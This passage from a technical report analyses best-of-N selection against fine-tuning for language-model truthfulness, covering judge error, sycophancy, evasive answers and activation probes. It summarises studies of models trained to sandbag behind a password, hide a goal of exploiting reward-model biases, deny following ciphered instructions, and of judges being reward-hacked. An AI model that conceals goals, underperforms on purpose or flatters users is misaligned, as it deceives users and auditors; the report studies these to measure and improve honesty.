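The first term is the risk that none of the samples is good enough, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss caused by the judge's errors. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample, so the judge's average squared error over the returned answers is at most N · ε², and its average error is at most √N · ε.

Huang and colleagues also showed that this second loss can occur. For any N, they could construct a model and a judge for which best-of-N loses about √(N · ε²), up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, the judge makes its errors on answers so rare that they turn up only when N is fairly large.

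The theorem describes the worst case, so accuracy need not decline with an imperfect judge. The yes/no judge from the previous section has ε² = 0.16, so the second term exceeds 1 beyond N = 6. The theorem would then allow every returned answer to be false, but actual accuracy keeps climbing towards 75%.

With the best choice of N, the worst-case loss of best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method loses an amount proportional to ε. At ε = 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and coverage. The gap closes when answers are either true or false, because the ideal model then makes every true answer more likely by the same factor, 1/p, and an N of about (1/p) · log(1/ε) is enough. For the trap example, where ε is about 0.1, this gives N = 6, close to the best value of 8.

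Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called InferenceTimePessimism. It draws N answers, calculates a cut-off from their scores, and then accepts answers with a probability proportional to how far their scores exceed the cut-off. A separate setting, β, limits how much more likely any answer can become, so drawing more samples no longer increases exposure to the judge's errors.

Huang and colleagues tested their new method with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. With 8,192 samples and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than the base model, while the new method was 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the new method gained 12.4%. They tuned β but kept N fixed, which favours their method, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

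In the reply introduced in the previous section, Sriraman and Block use win rate instead. Their limit on the loss has the same two parts, a coverage term that shrinks with N and an error term that grows with it, and well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The worst cases in the earlier paper depend on a small set of rare answers with very high rewards, which greatly affect the average reward but barely affect the win rate. Sriraman and Block do not claim the earlier theorem is wrong, and they agree that reward hacking remains a problem at large N.

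Their own, simpler fix is to draw N answers, keep the top 1/M by judge score, and return one of these at random. In the trap example with M = 4 and a large N, the top quarter consists of the traps, which are 1% of all answers, and true answers, which make up the other 24%, so 96% of the returned answers are true. That is higher than the 91% for best-of-8, and it does not fall as N grows. M still needs tuning. With M = 2, the top half also includes ordinary false answers and accuracy is 80%, and with M = 100, every returned answer is a trap.

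A fair best-of-N baseline needs an N tuned on questions outside the test set. Reporting results only for a very large N could understate how much selection can improve truthfulness.

### When a false answer costs more than no answer

The calculations so far treat a false answer as no worse than a missing one. Stroebl and colleagues penalized false answers in a programming experiment. They drew 200 programs per task and gave a model one point if the first program to pass the standard tests was correct. They deducted between zero and eight points if it was wrong, and gave nothing if no program passed. Even though they deducted nothing for computation, the best number of attempts with a penalty was often five or fewer, and for weak models it could be zero.

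Later acceptances are less reliable. In the earlier example with Llama 3.1 8B, 84% of programs accepted on the first attempt were correct, against 58% on the second. If a correct program earns one point and a wrong one loses two, a program accepted on the first attempt scores 0.84 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.52 points on average. One accepted on the second attempt scores −0.26, so it is better to stop after one rejection.

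The same reasoning applies to a truthfulness system that can say "I don't know" when the judge rejects everything.

### A judge may reward agreement

The judges in many best-of-N systems are models of human preference, and people do not always prefer the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

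They then tested best-of-N with such a judge, the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had learned from a mix of human and AI judgements. For comparison, they made a "non-sycophantic" version by starting each input with a short dialogue in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. A version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote 32 answers per prompt, and each judge picked the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32.

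The ordinary preference model consistently picked more sycophantic answers than the prompted version. But compared with no selection, selecting with it still reduced two of the three types of sycophancy measured: changing an answer to suit the user and repeating the user's mistakes.

In a second, harder experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from TruthfulQA and a podcast on health myths, and prompted Claude 1.3 to agree with them convincingly. They drew 4,096 answers for each misconception and chose among them using the ordinary preference model, the version prompted to be non-sycophantic, or an oracle that always picks a truthful answer if there is one. On average, selecting with the ordinary preference model reduced sycophancy, but less than selecting with the prompted version and much less than selecting with the oracle.

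On the hardest misconceptions, the oracle's pick was still sycophantic in about 25% of cases, which means that in those cases none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. The ordinary preference model's pick was sycophantic in about 75% of cases. So a truthful answer was available in roughly three-quarters of cases, and in about two-thirds of those the preference model picked a sycophantic one instead.

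A truthful answer's score also depends on how it is written. The preference model scored persuasive sycophantic answers above brief corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. A judge like this could favour a method that writes fuller explanations over one that gives short, equally true answers.

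These results concern models from 2023 and a base model instructed to mislead, so the percentages do not apply to current systems. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes two later tests of other forms of the behaviour: SYCON Bench, which measures how quickly a model changes its position under repeated pressure, and ELEPHANT, which measures excessive validation of the user's self-image. Both test how a model behaves, whereas the experiments with Claude 2's preference model show what a judge selects.

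### A judge of truth alone rewards evasion

As the smashed-mirror example showed, a judge that scores only truthfulness can pick a useless answer. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are true and informative, 10% are evasive, such as "I have no comment", and 60% are false. Evasive answers count as truthful, so the model's truthfulness score is 40% without selection. The table compares three selection judges that never mark a false answer as true.

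| Selection judge | Truthful, N = 4 | True and informative, N = 4 | Truthful, N = 16 | True and informative, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one answer) | 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Truth only, random choice among truthful answers | 87% | 65% | over 99% | 75% |
| Truth only, evasive answers score highest | 87% | 53% | over 99% | 19% |
| Requires truth and informativeness | 79% | 76% | over 99% | over 99% |

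The third row shows the realistic danger. An evasive answer contains nothing that could be false, so a graded judge may well score it above an answer that makes a claim. At N = 16, the system is truthful almost every time but gives fewer useful answers than it did without selection.

Requiring answers to be informative as well as true lowers truthfulness by 8 points at N = 4 but raises the share of answers that are both from 53% to 76%. Truthfulness falls because the judge scores evasive and false answers as equally bad when no good answer is available. On truthfulness alone, this judge ranks last of the three.

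Multiplying a truth score by an informativeness score has a similar effect, and it can also let a false answer win by being informative. Suppose a judge wrongly gives a truth score of 0.4 to a detailed false answer whose informativeness is 1.0. The product is 0.4. "I have no comment", with 1.0 for truth and 0.1 for informativeness, gets 0.1, so best-of-N selects the false answer. Discarding every answer below a certain truth score and ranking the rest by informativeness avoids this error but adds a threshold to tune.

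Deleting text can raise a score much as refusing to answer does. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took 916 answers that a detector had flagged as containing claims absent from the source documents. They split each answer into single claims and used a language model to check each one against the source. They compared three repairs for unsupported claims: deleting them, replacing them with source text where possible, and rewriting them where possible. Deletion reduced judged hallucination the most and kept 64% of the text, while rewriting reduced it the least and kept 80%. The researchers did not measure whether the repaired answers were still useful, and they warn that deleting more text can make a system look arbitrarily good on a hallucination metric.

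### When the same judge selects and scores

Suppose the previous section's yes/no judge, which accepts 90% of true answers and 20% of false ones, has both jobs. With 40% of single answers true, it reports a truthfulness score of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 48%. Best-of-N returns an accepted answer whenever there is one, so the reported score becomes the chance that the judge accepts at least one of N answers:

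reported score = 1 − 0.52^N

At N = 4, the judge marks 93% of the selected answers correct, while the true accuracy is 70%. A real gain of 30 points therefore appears as 45.

| Answers drawn | True accuracy | Score from the selection judge | Score from an independent judge with the same error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 57% | 73% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 93% | 69% |
| 8 | 75% | 99.5% | 72% |
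| Limit | 75% | 100% | 72.5% |

This inflation can reverse a comparison. A fine-tuned model that is truthful on 80% of these questions, and was trained without this judge, would score 76%. Best-of-4 would score 93% with the same judge, despite being 10 points less truthful. Training the fine-tuned model against the scoring judge would inflate its score too, by an amount that is hard to predict.

Stroebl and colleagues point out that their main result depended on using different tests for selection and scoring. If they had used the benchmark's standard tests for both, they would not have seen the difference between weak and strong models' accepted programs.

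### Separate judges, human checks and corrections

Using a second judge removes the inflation if its errors are independent of the first judge's. It does not give the true accuracy, though. With the error rates above, the independent judge reports a gain of 21 points where the real gain is 30. In general, if a judge accepts a fraction *a* of true answers and *b* of false ones, then

reported score = b + (a − b) × true accuracy

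The reported gain is therefore a − b times the real one, here 0.7 times. Rearranging gives a correction:

true accuracy = (reported score − b) / (a − b)

For the independent judge at N = 4, this correction turns 69% back into 70%. For the judge that also selected the answers, it turns 93% into 104%, which is impossible. Selection has changed that judge's error rates, because the false answers it selects are mostly ones it accepted. It accepts 20% of false answers in general but 77% of the false answers that best-of-4 returns. The correction works only if *a* and *b* hold for the answers under test. It also magnifies statistical noise, by a factor of 1.4 in this example.

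People can estimate those rates by checking a random sample of the returned answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. If 70% of the returned answers are true, a check of 200 of them gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. That is enough to show that a reported score of 93% is too high, but not to distinguish two methods that are 3 points apart.

People who judge answers need a way to check the facts. The crowd-workers in the study by Sharma and colleagues had no access to the internet or other fact-checking tools, and the harder the misconception, the less reliably they preferred the truthful answer. Giving the scoring judge information that the selection judge lacks can help for the same reason. Claude 2 marked the results in the best-of-4,096 experiment, but it only had to decide whether an answer refuted a misconception the researchers had already identified, which is easier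 than judging an unfamiliar claim.

Using a different model as the second judge does not guarantee that its errors are independent of the first's. Both may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training text, or the same mistakes from shared labels. Suppose both have the error rates above, but the second accepts 80% of the false answers that the first accepts. It would then score best-of-4 at 82%, which is closer to the truth than the selection judge's 93% but still 12 points too high. Applying the correction formula would raise the estimate to 89%. The second judge's overall error rate does not reveal this problem. Detecting it requires measuring how often the second judge accepts false answers that the first has accepted.

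A probe that reads the model's internal activations might make different errors from a judge that reads the text. But if the probe was trained on a text judge's labels, it could learn that judge's errors too.

### Agreement on the order, disagreement on the size

The repair study shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Mulakkayala and colleagues used Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-32B both to decide which claims needed repair and to mark the repaired answers. Because of this overlap, they added two judges from other model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemma 2 27B. The table gives the fall in the share of answers that each judge labelled hallucinatory.

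| Scoring judge | After deletion | After rewriting | Rewriting as a share of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.2 points | 28.4 points | 72% |
| Llama | 26.1 points | 20.9 points | 80% |
| Gemma | 4.3 points | 1.5 points | 36% |

The last column is this report's own calculation. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, with deletion first, then source text, then rewriting. But the size of the effect differed about ninefold between Qwen and Gemma for deletion, and more than 18-fold for rewriting.

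The largest effects came from the judge that had also chosen the claims to repair, as would happen if it made the same errors in both roles. This doesn't prove that shared errors were the cause, because the judges differed in other ways. Gemma labelled more than 94% of answers as hallucinatory in every condition, so its labels could show little improvement. All three judges were poor at recognising clean answers. Of the answers that human annotators had marked as free of hallucination, Qwen agreed on 26%, Llama on 22% and Gemma on 2%.

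Agreement between judges on the ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. Deletion leaves less text for a judge to flag, so even judges with very different errors would probably rank deletion first.

A comparison between best-of-N and another method depends more on the ratio of their gains than on the size of either gain. If an independent judge has the same error rates on both methods' answers, the factor a − b cancels out of that ratio. The table partly supports this, since Qwen and Llama differ by 13 points on deletion but give similar ratios. Gemma's ratio is much lower, but it is based on a gain of 1.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.5).

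## True answers that more sampling does not find

Best-of-N fails when none of the N candidates is true, however good the judge is. Fine-tuning and steering change which answers the model writes, so they can improve on best-of-N the most on questions that the base model almost never answers truthfully.

### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that the base model gives to good answers. For a single question, it is p, the chance that one sampled answer is true. For a benchmark, researchers usually report pass@N, the share of questions on which at least one of N samples is correct.

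A model may give the true answer to a question often, rarely or never. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Chance that one answer is true | At least one true in 4 samples | In 64 samples | In 1,000 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% | 6 |
| 1 in 30 | 13% | 89% | over 99% | 89 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 6% | 63% | 2,995 |
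| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004% | 0.06% | 1% | about 300,000 |

When a model has a 40% chance of giving the true answer in each sample, a handful of samples is enough to find it, and the result depends on whether the judge picks it. If the chance is 1 in 30, the result depends heavily on N. If it is 1 in 100,000, no realistic number of samples will help.

A true answer that never appears in one set of samples may appear in a larger one. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible answer has some chance of being sampled unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. If an experimenter draws 1,000 answers and none is true, the probability p that a single sample is true could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

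### When a method wins at every N

If a fine-tuned model answering once is more truthful than best-of-N on the base model at every N tried, the judge may have passed over true answers among the candidates. Comparing the fine-tuned model with pass@N, which assumes a perfect judge, tests this. In the earlier example, with p = 0.4 and a fine-tuned model that is truthful 80% of the time, the judge was the cause, because best-of-N with a perfect judge would have been ahead from N = 4.

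If the fine-tuned model also beats pass@N, the base model's samples often contained no true answer to questions that the fine-tuned model gets right. Either training taught the model something it did not know, or it made a rare answer common, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these. Suppose training raises the chance of a true answer from 1 in 1,000 to 60%. With a perfect judge, the base model reaches 6% at best-of-64 and needs 916 samples to reach 60%. An experimenter who stopped at 64 samples would see the fine-tuned model far ahead at every N, even though it had learned no new facts.

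Drawing more samples can help settle the matter, as can checking whether the training data contained the relevant facts. A third approach is to show the base model the true answer and test whether it can distinguish it from its own false ones.

### Choosing among 30 answers with a probe

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question in the TriviaQA trivia dataset from small Mistral and Llama models. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once. Majority voting would return Caerleon, and a random sample of four of the 30 answers would include Blaenavon only 13% of the time.

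They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether an answer was correct. It read the activations at the last token of the answer, such as the end of "Blaenavon", because correctness was easiest to predict around there. When they used the probe to choose among the 30 answers, it picked Blaenavon. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, choosing answers this way raised accuracy by up to 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The probe hardly helped on questions the model already mostly got right.

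These gains do not always raise the overall score. The table shows the accuracy of base Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, with some groups left out.

| What the 30 samples contained | Greedy answer | Most common answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the right answer | 98% | 100% | 91% |
| Right and wrong answers at similar rates | 48% | 52% | 54% |
| Mostly one wrong answer, the right one at least once | 3% | 0% | 27% |
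| Mostly one wrong answer, the right one never | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All questions | 63% | 65% | 62% |

The probe recovered some rare right answers but lost some common ones, and overall it did slightly worse than greedy decoding. On a set of mathematics problems, however, it reached 60% accuracy, compared with 25% for greedy decoding. A probe trained on one kind of task worked poorly on others, so one trained on trivia might not judge TruthfulQA answers well.

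For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of questions with at least one right answer levelled off at around 30 samples. This does not show whether the model lacked the remaining answers or was very unlikely to write them.

### A thousand answers per question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied that question with 1,000 samples. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. A larger model from another family compared each sampled answer with the reference answer. For some tests, they added the reference answer to the candidates if the model had not produced it.

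Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge in terms of ranking. For each question, they pair every true answer with every false one and calculate the share of pairs in which the true answer gets the higher score. With two true and four false answers there are eight pairs, so ranking five of them correctly gives 0.625. The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives to the answer or to the word "True" when asked to check it. It can also come from a probe. If the probe ranks answers better than any of the output-based scores, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

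The probe did better for every model and every type of question. On average, it beat the best output-based score by 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. It was trained on separate questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding, with each correct answer paired with a wrong one that the model had also produced. This was meant to teach the probe to compare answers to the same question rather than recognise questions that are hard for the model.

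They also used the probe as the judge for best-of-1,000:

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy, average of the three models |
|---|---|
| At random from the 1,000 samples | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common answer | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect judge | 44.3% |

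Using a trained probe to choose among a thousand samples gained 2.5 points over greedy decoding, a relative improvement of 12% according to the paper. Choosing the most probable answer, without a probe, gained 1.1 points. The probe's gain is 10.4 points when measured against a random sample, so the choice of baseline changes the apparent value of selection fourfold. The probe captured about 11% of the gain over greedy decoding that a perfect judge would have made. As the researchers acknowledge, some of the perfect judge's score probably reflects guessing, because a model that names enough record labels will sometimes name the right one by chance.

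On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never written it. This figure fell to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1% and had written no other correct answer. Adding the missing reference answers to the candidates would have raised the probe's accuracy by 8.3 points, over three times its gain over greedy decoding when choosing only among answers the model wrote.

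The probe is unlikely to have been reacting to the unfamiliar wording of the reference answer, which came from a dataset. In its training data, the correct examples were greedy answers and the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, so if anything it would have learned to give higher scores to answers that the model was likely to write.

A fine-tuned model that started giving these answers would beat best-of-1,000 sampling with a perfect judge, without having learned any new facts. For the other questions with no true sample, roughly 47% of the total, the model may not know the answer. But this is only one kind of probe, and a better way of reading the activations might find more true answers.

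### Reaching more facts with the same weights

A later study shows that a model's coverage can rise without any change to its weights. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can each answer directly or reason in writing first. They used two sets of short factual questions and drew up to 100 answers in each mode. For every model and both question sets, pass@k was higher with reasoning on, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on one set, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k.

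In that set, 90% of the questions needed only a single fact, and the others did not benefit more from reasoning, so reasoning probably does not help mainly by breaking hard questions into easier steps. Instead, the extra tokens apparently give the model room for more computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, single-answer accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other.

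That accounted for only part of the improvement. The researchers also extracted the related facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. With the same number of samples, reasoning beats even a perfect judge choosing among the model's direct answers, and reasoning can't have added knowledge because the weights are the same in both cases.

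In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon and colleagues report a similar result across a range of models. The strongest models encode nearly all the facts in the paper's new benchmark but still often fail to recall them, and reasoning recovers a substantial fraction of the failures. If this holds more widely, then when fine-tuning produces a gain that sampling cannot match, better recall is a more likely cause in a frontier model than in a small one, which has more facts still to learn.

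### Models that know the answer and misreport it

A model can also have a low p because it misreports what it knows. Coverage is then the chance that it gives the honest answer anyway. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, an Anthropic study, compared ways to make such models more honest in five settings:

- Harm Pressure is the case described earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to users who seem to intend harm.
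- In MASK, the prompt gives the same model a role that encourages lying, such as a campaign worker who has to defend a candidate's record.
- In Password Lock, the researchers trained the model to do worse at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password.
- In Secret Side Constraint, they trained it to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny doing so.
- In the auditing game, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 has a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. It also has training to conceal this.

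In honesty fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of honest replies to prompts that encourage deception. On average, this raised the share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asks for honesty raised it to 65%. None of the training examples came from the five settings, so the training could not have taught the model the facts it was misreporting. Fine-tuning on unrelated material, such as code and web text, helped much less, so the model forgetting its training to lie does not fully explain the improvement.

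Activation steering raised honesty less than the simpler methods did. Wang and colleagues built the steering vector from a single pair of replies, one admitting to a harmful goal and one denying it. They also tried adding random noise to the activations, which worked extremely well in Password Lock but did not increase honesty elsewhere. A third technique, which did no better than prompting, steered the model towards dishonesty during honesty fine-tuning so that it would learn to compensate and become more honest once the steering stopped.

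### Four prompted samples against one

Wang and colleagues also measured pass@k, here the chance that at least one of k answers is honest. They gave the original model their best honesty prompt and drew four answers per question. In every setting except Secret Side Constraint, pass@4 was higher than the fine-tuned model's honesty rate with a single answer. They conclude that four prompted samples are about as useful as an honesty-tuned model for auditing the model with the hidden goal.

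The fine-tuned model had one attempt per question and the original model had four, so the comparison does not show that honesty fine-tuning is worth only about four samples. In the auditing game, the fine-tuned model answered honestly 36% of the time. If that chance were the same for every question, four attempts would include at least one honest answer 83% of the time. The true figure would be lower if some questions were harder than others, but almost certainly well above 36%.

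The original model was also prompted, so the result combines the effects of prompting and resampling. Isolating the effect of resampling would require comparing four prompted answers with one prompted answer. In the study's main results for the auditing game, prompting produced honest answers 10% of the time. At that rate, four samples would include an honest answer at most 34% of the time, slightly below the fine-tuned model's 36%, so the four-sample result probably also depended on a stronger prompt. The fine-tuned model can be prompted too, and the researchers describe four prompted samples from the original model only as "competitive" with that combination in the auditing game.

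Each Harm Pressure question also has only two options, so a model that chose at random would give the right answer at least once in four attempts 94% of the time. Pass@4 would count this as honesty, even though the answers would give the user no information.

Finally, pass@4 is the score of a perfect judge, so it assumes that someone can recognise the honest answer.

### Who can recognise the honest answer

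Wang and colleagues argue that this assumption can be reasonable in an audit, because the auditor needs only one good lead. Suppose an auditor asks a model 32 times whether it has hidden goals, and the model describes one in a single reply and denies having any in the other 31. The auditor can flag that reply and run follow-up experiments to check it. If the model admits to a preference for chocolate in recipes, for example, the auditor can ask for recipes and count how many contain chocolate.

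The follow-up is essential because pass@k does not count false confessions. If a model without a hidden goal claimed to have one in 2% of its replies, an auditor who sampled 32 replies would see at least one false confession 48% of the time.

Ordinary users usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, and they want one reply they can rely on. If three replies give the same dishonest answer and the fourth gives the honest one, they have no reason to trust the fourth. Majority voting would return the dishonest answer, and picking a reply at random would be no better than sampling once.

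A lie detector could choose the answer, but it would make mistakes. In the Anthropic study, asking the original model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82, meaning it rates a random honest response as more truthful than a random dishonest one 82% of the time. Suppose one of four answers is honest and the same accuracy holds among answers to a single question. The detector then picks the honest answer only if it rates that answer above all three lies. If the lies are independent, the chance of this is between 55% (0.82³) and 82%, depending on how much the detector's accuracy varies between honest answers. Pass@4 would count all of these questions as successes, including those where the detector picks a lie.

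### Ten samples for every method

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested censored Chinese models from the Qwen family with 90 questions on politically sensitive topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, which suggests that they had knowledge their training suppressed. The researchers drew ten answers per question from the original models and from each modified version, and checked them against more than 1,500 facts obtained from an uncensored model.

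Ten answers from the original Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts, while a version with honesty fine-tuning revealed 73%. This gap can't be due to an unequal number of samples. The training data was unrelated to the censored topics, so fine-tuning must have made the model much more likely to output facts it had already learned.

A fact counted toward these figures only if the ten answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. This is stricter than pass@10, which would count a fact that was stated once and contradicted twice, so the 26% may understate what the original model's answers contained. The choice of questions, however, raised the original model's figure, because the researchers preferred questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully to ones that it always refused.

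Changing the prompt also made these facts appear more often, including in much larger models. Casademunt and colleagues put 16 example questions with truthful answers before the real question when testing DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three models' answers then contained notably more facts and fewer lies. In the smaller Qwen models, even unrelated chat examples helped. As with fine-tuning, a fair test would therefore let best-of-N use a good prompt too.

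The censored models were also good at detecting their own false answers. When the prompt presented an answer as another model's work, they classified it almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. A censored model could therefore choose among its own answers for users who cannot tell which one is true. The tests left out ambiguous answers, though, so choosing the best of ten would probably be harder.

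## How much of a fine-tuning gain selection can match

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's truthfulness from 40% to 80%, while best-of-4 on the original model reaches 70%. Selection has gained 30 points and fine-tuning 40, so selection has matched 75% of the gain. That ratio is the matched share:

matched share = (best-of-N score − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score)

The equivalent N is the smallest N at which best-of-N on the base model reaches the fine-tuned model's score. If every answer has a 40% chance of being true, a perfect judge reaches 78% with three answers and 87% with four, so the equivalent N is 4 for a fine-tuned model that scores between those two figures. With the imperfect judge from earlier sections, best-of-N levels off at 75% and never reaches that score, so there is no equivalent N. Neither measure is standard in the literature. Worked figures without a source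 are this report's own calculations.

The matched share depends on N and the judge, so it means little unless both are reported. With the imperfect judge, it rises from 42% at N = 2 to 75% at N = 4 and 88% at very large N. It exceeds 100% when selection beats fine-tuning, and it is negative when selection makes the answers worse. It is unreliable when the fine-tuning gain is small. For example, if the base model scores 50%, best-of-N 52% and the fine-tuned model 54%, the share is 50%, but an error of one point in each score could move it anywhere from 0% to 100%.

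### Equal scores from different answers

Even if best-of-N sampling matches all of a fine-tuning gain, that does not show that fine-tuning worked by selection. Suppose a base model answers 40 of 100 questions truthfully, and best-of-4 and fine-tuning each raise that to 60. Both methods could have gained the same 20 questions. Or fine-tuning could have taught the model 20 facts it never produced before, while best-of-4 gained 20 other questions that the model already answered correctly some of the time.

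Comparing the two methods question by question would help to tell these cases apart. So would a fourth score, from best-of-N on the fine-tuned model:

| | One answer | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A | B |
| Fine-tuned model | C | D |

A and B are the base model's truthfulness scores with a single sample and with best-of-N, and C and D are the same two scores for the fine-tuned model. Papers usually report the single-sample gain from fine-tuning, C − A. The share of that gain that best-of-N on the base model matches is (B − A) / (C − A). For someone who intends to use best-of-N anyway, the benefit of fine-tuning is D − B, which can be much smaller than C − A. All four scores need the same questions and the same scoring judge, which should not be the judge that selects among the N samples. B and D also need the same N and the same selection judge.

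In the example, D could be close to 60 if both methods help on the same questions, and as high as 80 if they help on different ones. A low D can have more than one cause. Fine-tuning often makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves the judge fewer distinct answers to choose from. Selection may also add nothing if training has already pushed the model towards the answers the judge prefers.

### WebGPT: selection ahead of reinforcement learning

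OpenAI made a comparison of this kind with WebGPT, its version of GPT-3 that could search the web (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021). The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a text-based browser to answer questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They then had people compare pairs of answers and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. The same reward model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning and the scores for best-of-N.

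For the largest model (175 billion parameters), people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, and preferred the model with reinforcement learning to that same baseline 58% of the time. Since 50% would mean no improvement, selection gained 18 points and reinforcement learning gained 8, a matched share of 225%. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 brought little further benefit, so D − B was close to zero.

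Nakano and colleagues suggest four reasons why selection did better:

- Having many attempts may help simply because it uses more computation per answer.
- Web searches are unpredictable. With 64 attempts the model can visit many more sites, and the reward model can judge what it found with hindsight.
- Most of the reward model's training data came from the imitation-trained model and from best-of-N, which may have made it harder for best-of-N to exploit its errors than for reinforcement learning.
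- Reinforcement learning needs its settings tuned, and best-of-N does not.

The first two advantages come from making several attempts, so a fine-tuned model answering once does not have them. The third is specific to how OpenAI collected its data, so selection might have matched a smaller share of the gain with a reward model trained on other answers. To explain why the combination added so little, they point out that both methods optimise against the same fallible reward model, and that reinforcement learning makes the model's attempts less varied.

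The size of a fine-tuning gain also depends on the base score. Nakano and colleagues first saw a larger gap between their imitation-trained model and the one trained with reinforcement learning, but they closed much of it just by tuning the imitation-trained model's training length and sampling temperature.

WebGPT examines how best to divide a fixed amount of computation per answer between a larger model and more samples. Drawing several samples and selecting the best was generally worthwhile, but only up to a point. The efficient combinations were 4 samples for the 760-million-parameter model, 16 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 64 for the 175-billion-parameter model. The published WebGPT results use these three pairings, without reinforcement learning.

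On TruthfulQA, 75% of the largest WebGPT model's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. It beat GPT-3 on both measures, but the comparison doesn't include a score for the same WebGPT model answering only once. People scored WebGPT's answers, which were unlike those used to train the automatic judge, while the automatic judge scored GPT-3's. Cutting WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens also left about 3% of them empty, and empty answers count as truthful.

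The preference figures of 68% and 58% do not measure truthfulness directly either. The people comparing answers considered accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, so a better-written answer could win without being more accurate. To measure how much of a truthfulness gain best-of-N sampling can match, researchers need a score that counts false claims.

### A model that corrects its own claims

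In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to correct or withdraw false claims in its own long answers. The test set has 999 questions on biography, medicine, law and citations. Before this training, an average answer contained about 64 checkable claims, of which 17.5 were false according to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

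The system has four steps:

1. Gemma writes an answer. One probe marks each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim, and a second estimates the chance that the claim is false.
2. If that chance is at least 70%, the system opens a separate prompt and asks Gemma to maintain, correct or retract the claim. A correction has to supply the right fact. A retraction only has to say specifically what was wrong or doubtful.
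3. Another probe estimates the chance that the correction or retraction succeeds. During training this estimate is the main part of the reward for reinforcement learning. When the model answers questions, it can serve as the selection judge.
4. The system either inserts the correction into the answer, so that Gemma carries on writing from there, or stores it separately and leaves the answer as it was.

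Best-of-N works slightly differently here than in earlier sections. For each flagged claim, the system draws N responses and takes a majority vote on whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim. It then returns the response with the highest probe score among those with the winning action.

### Where the 58% comes from

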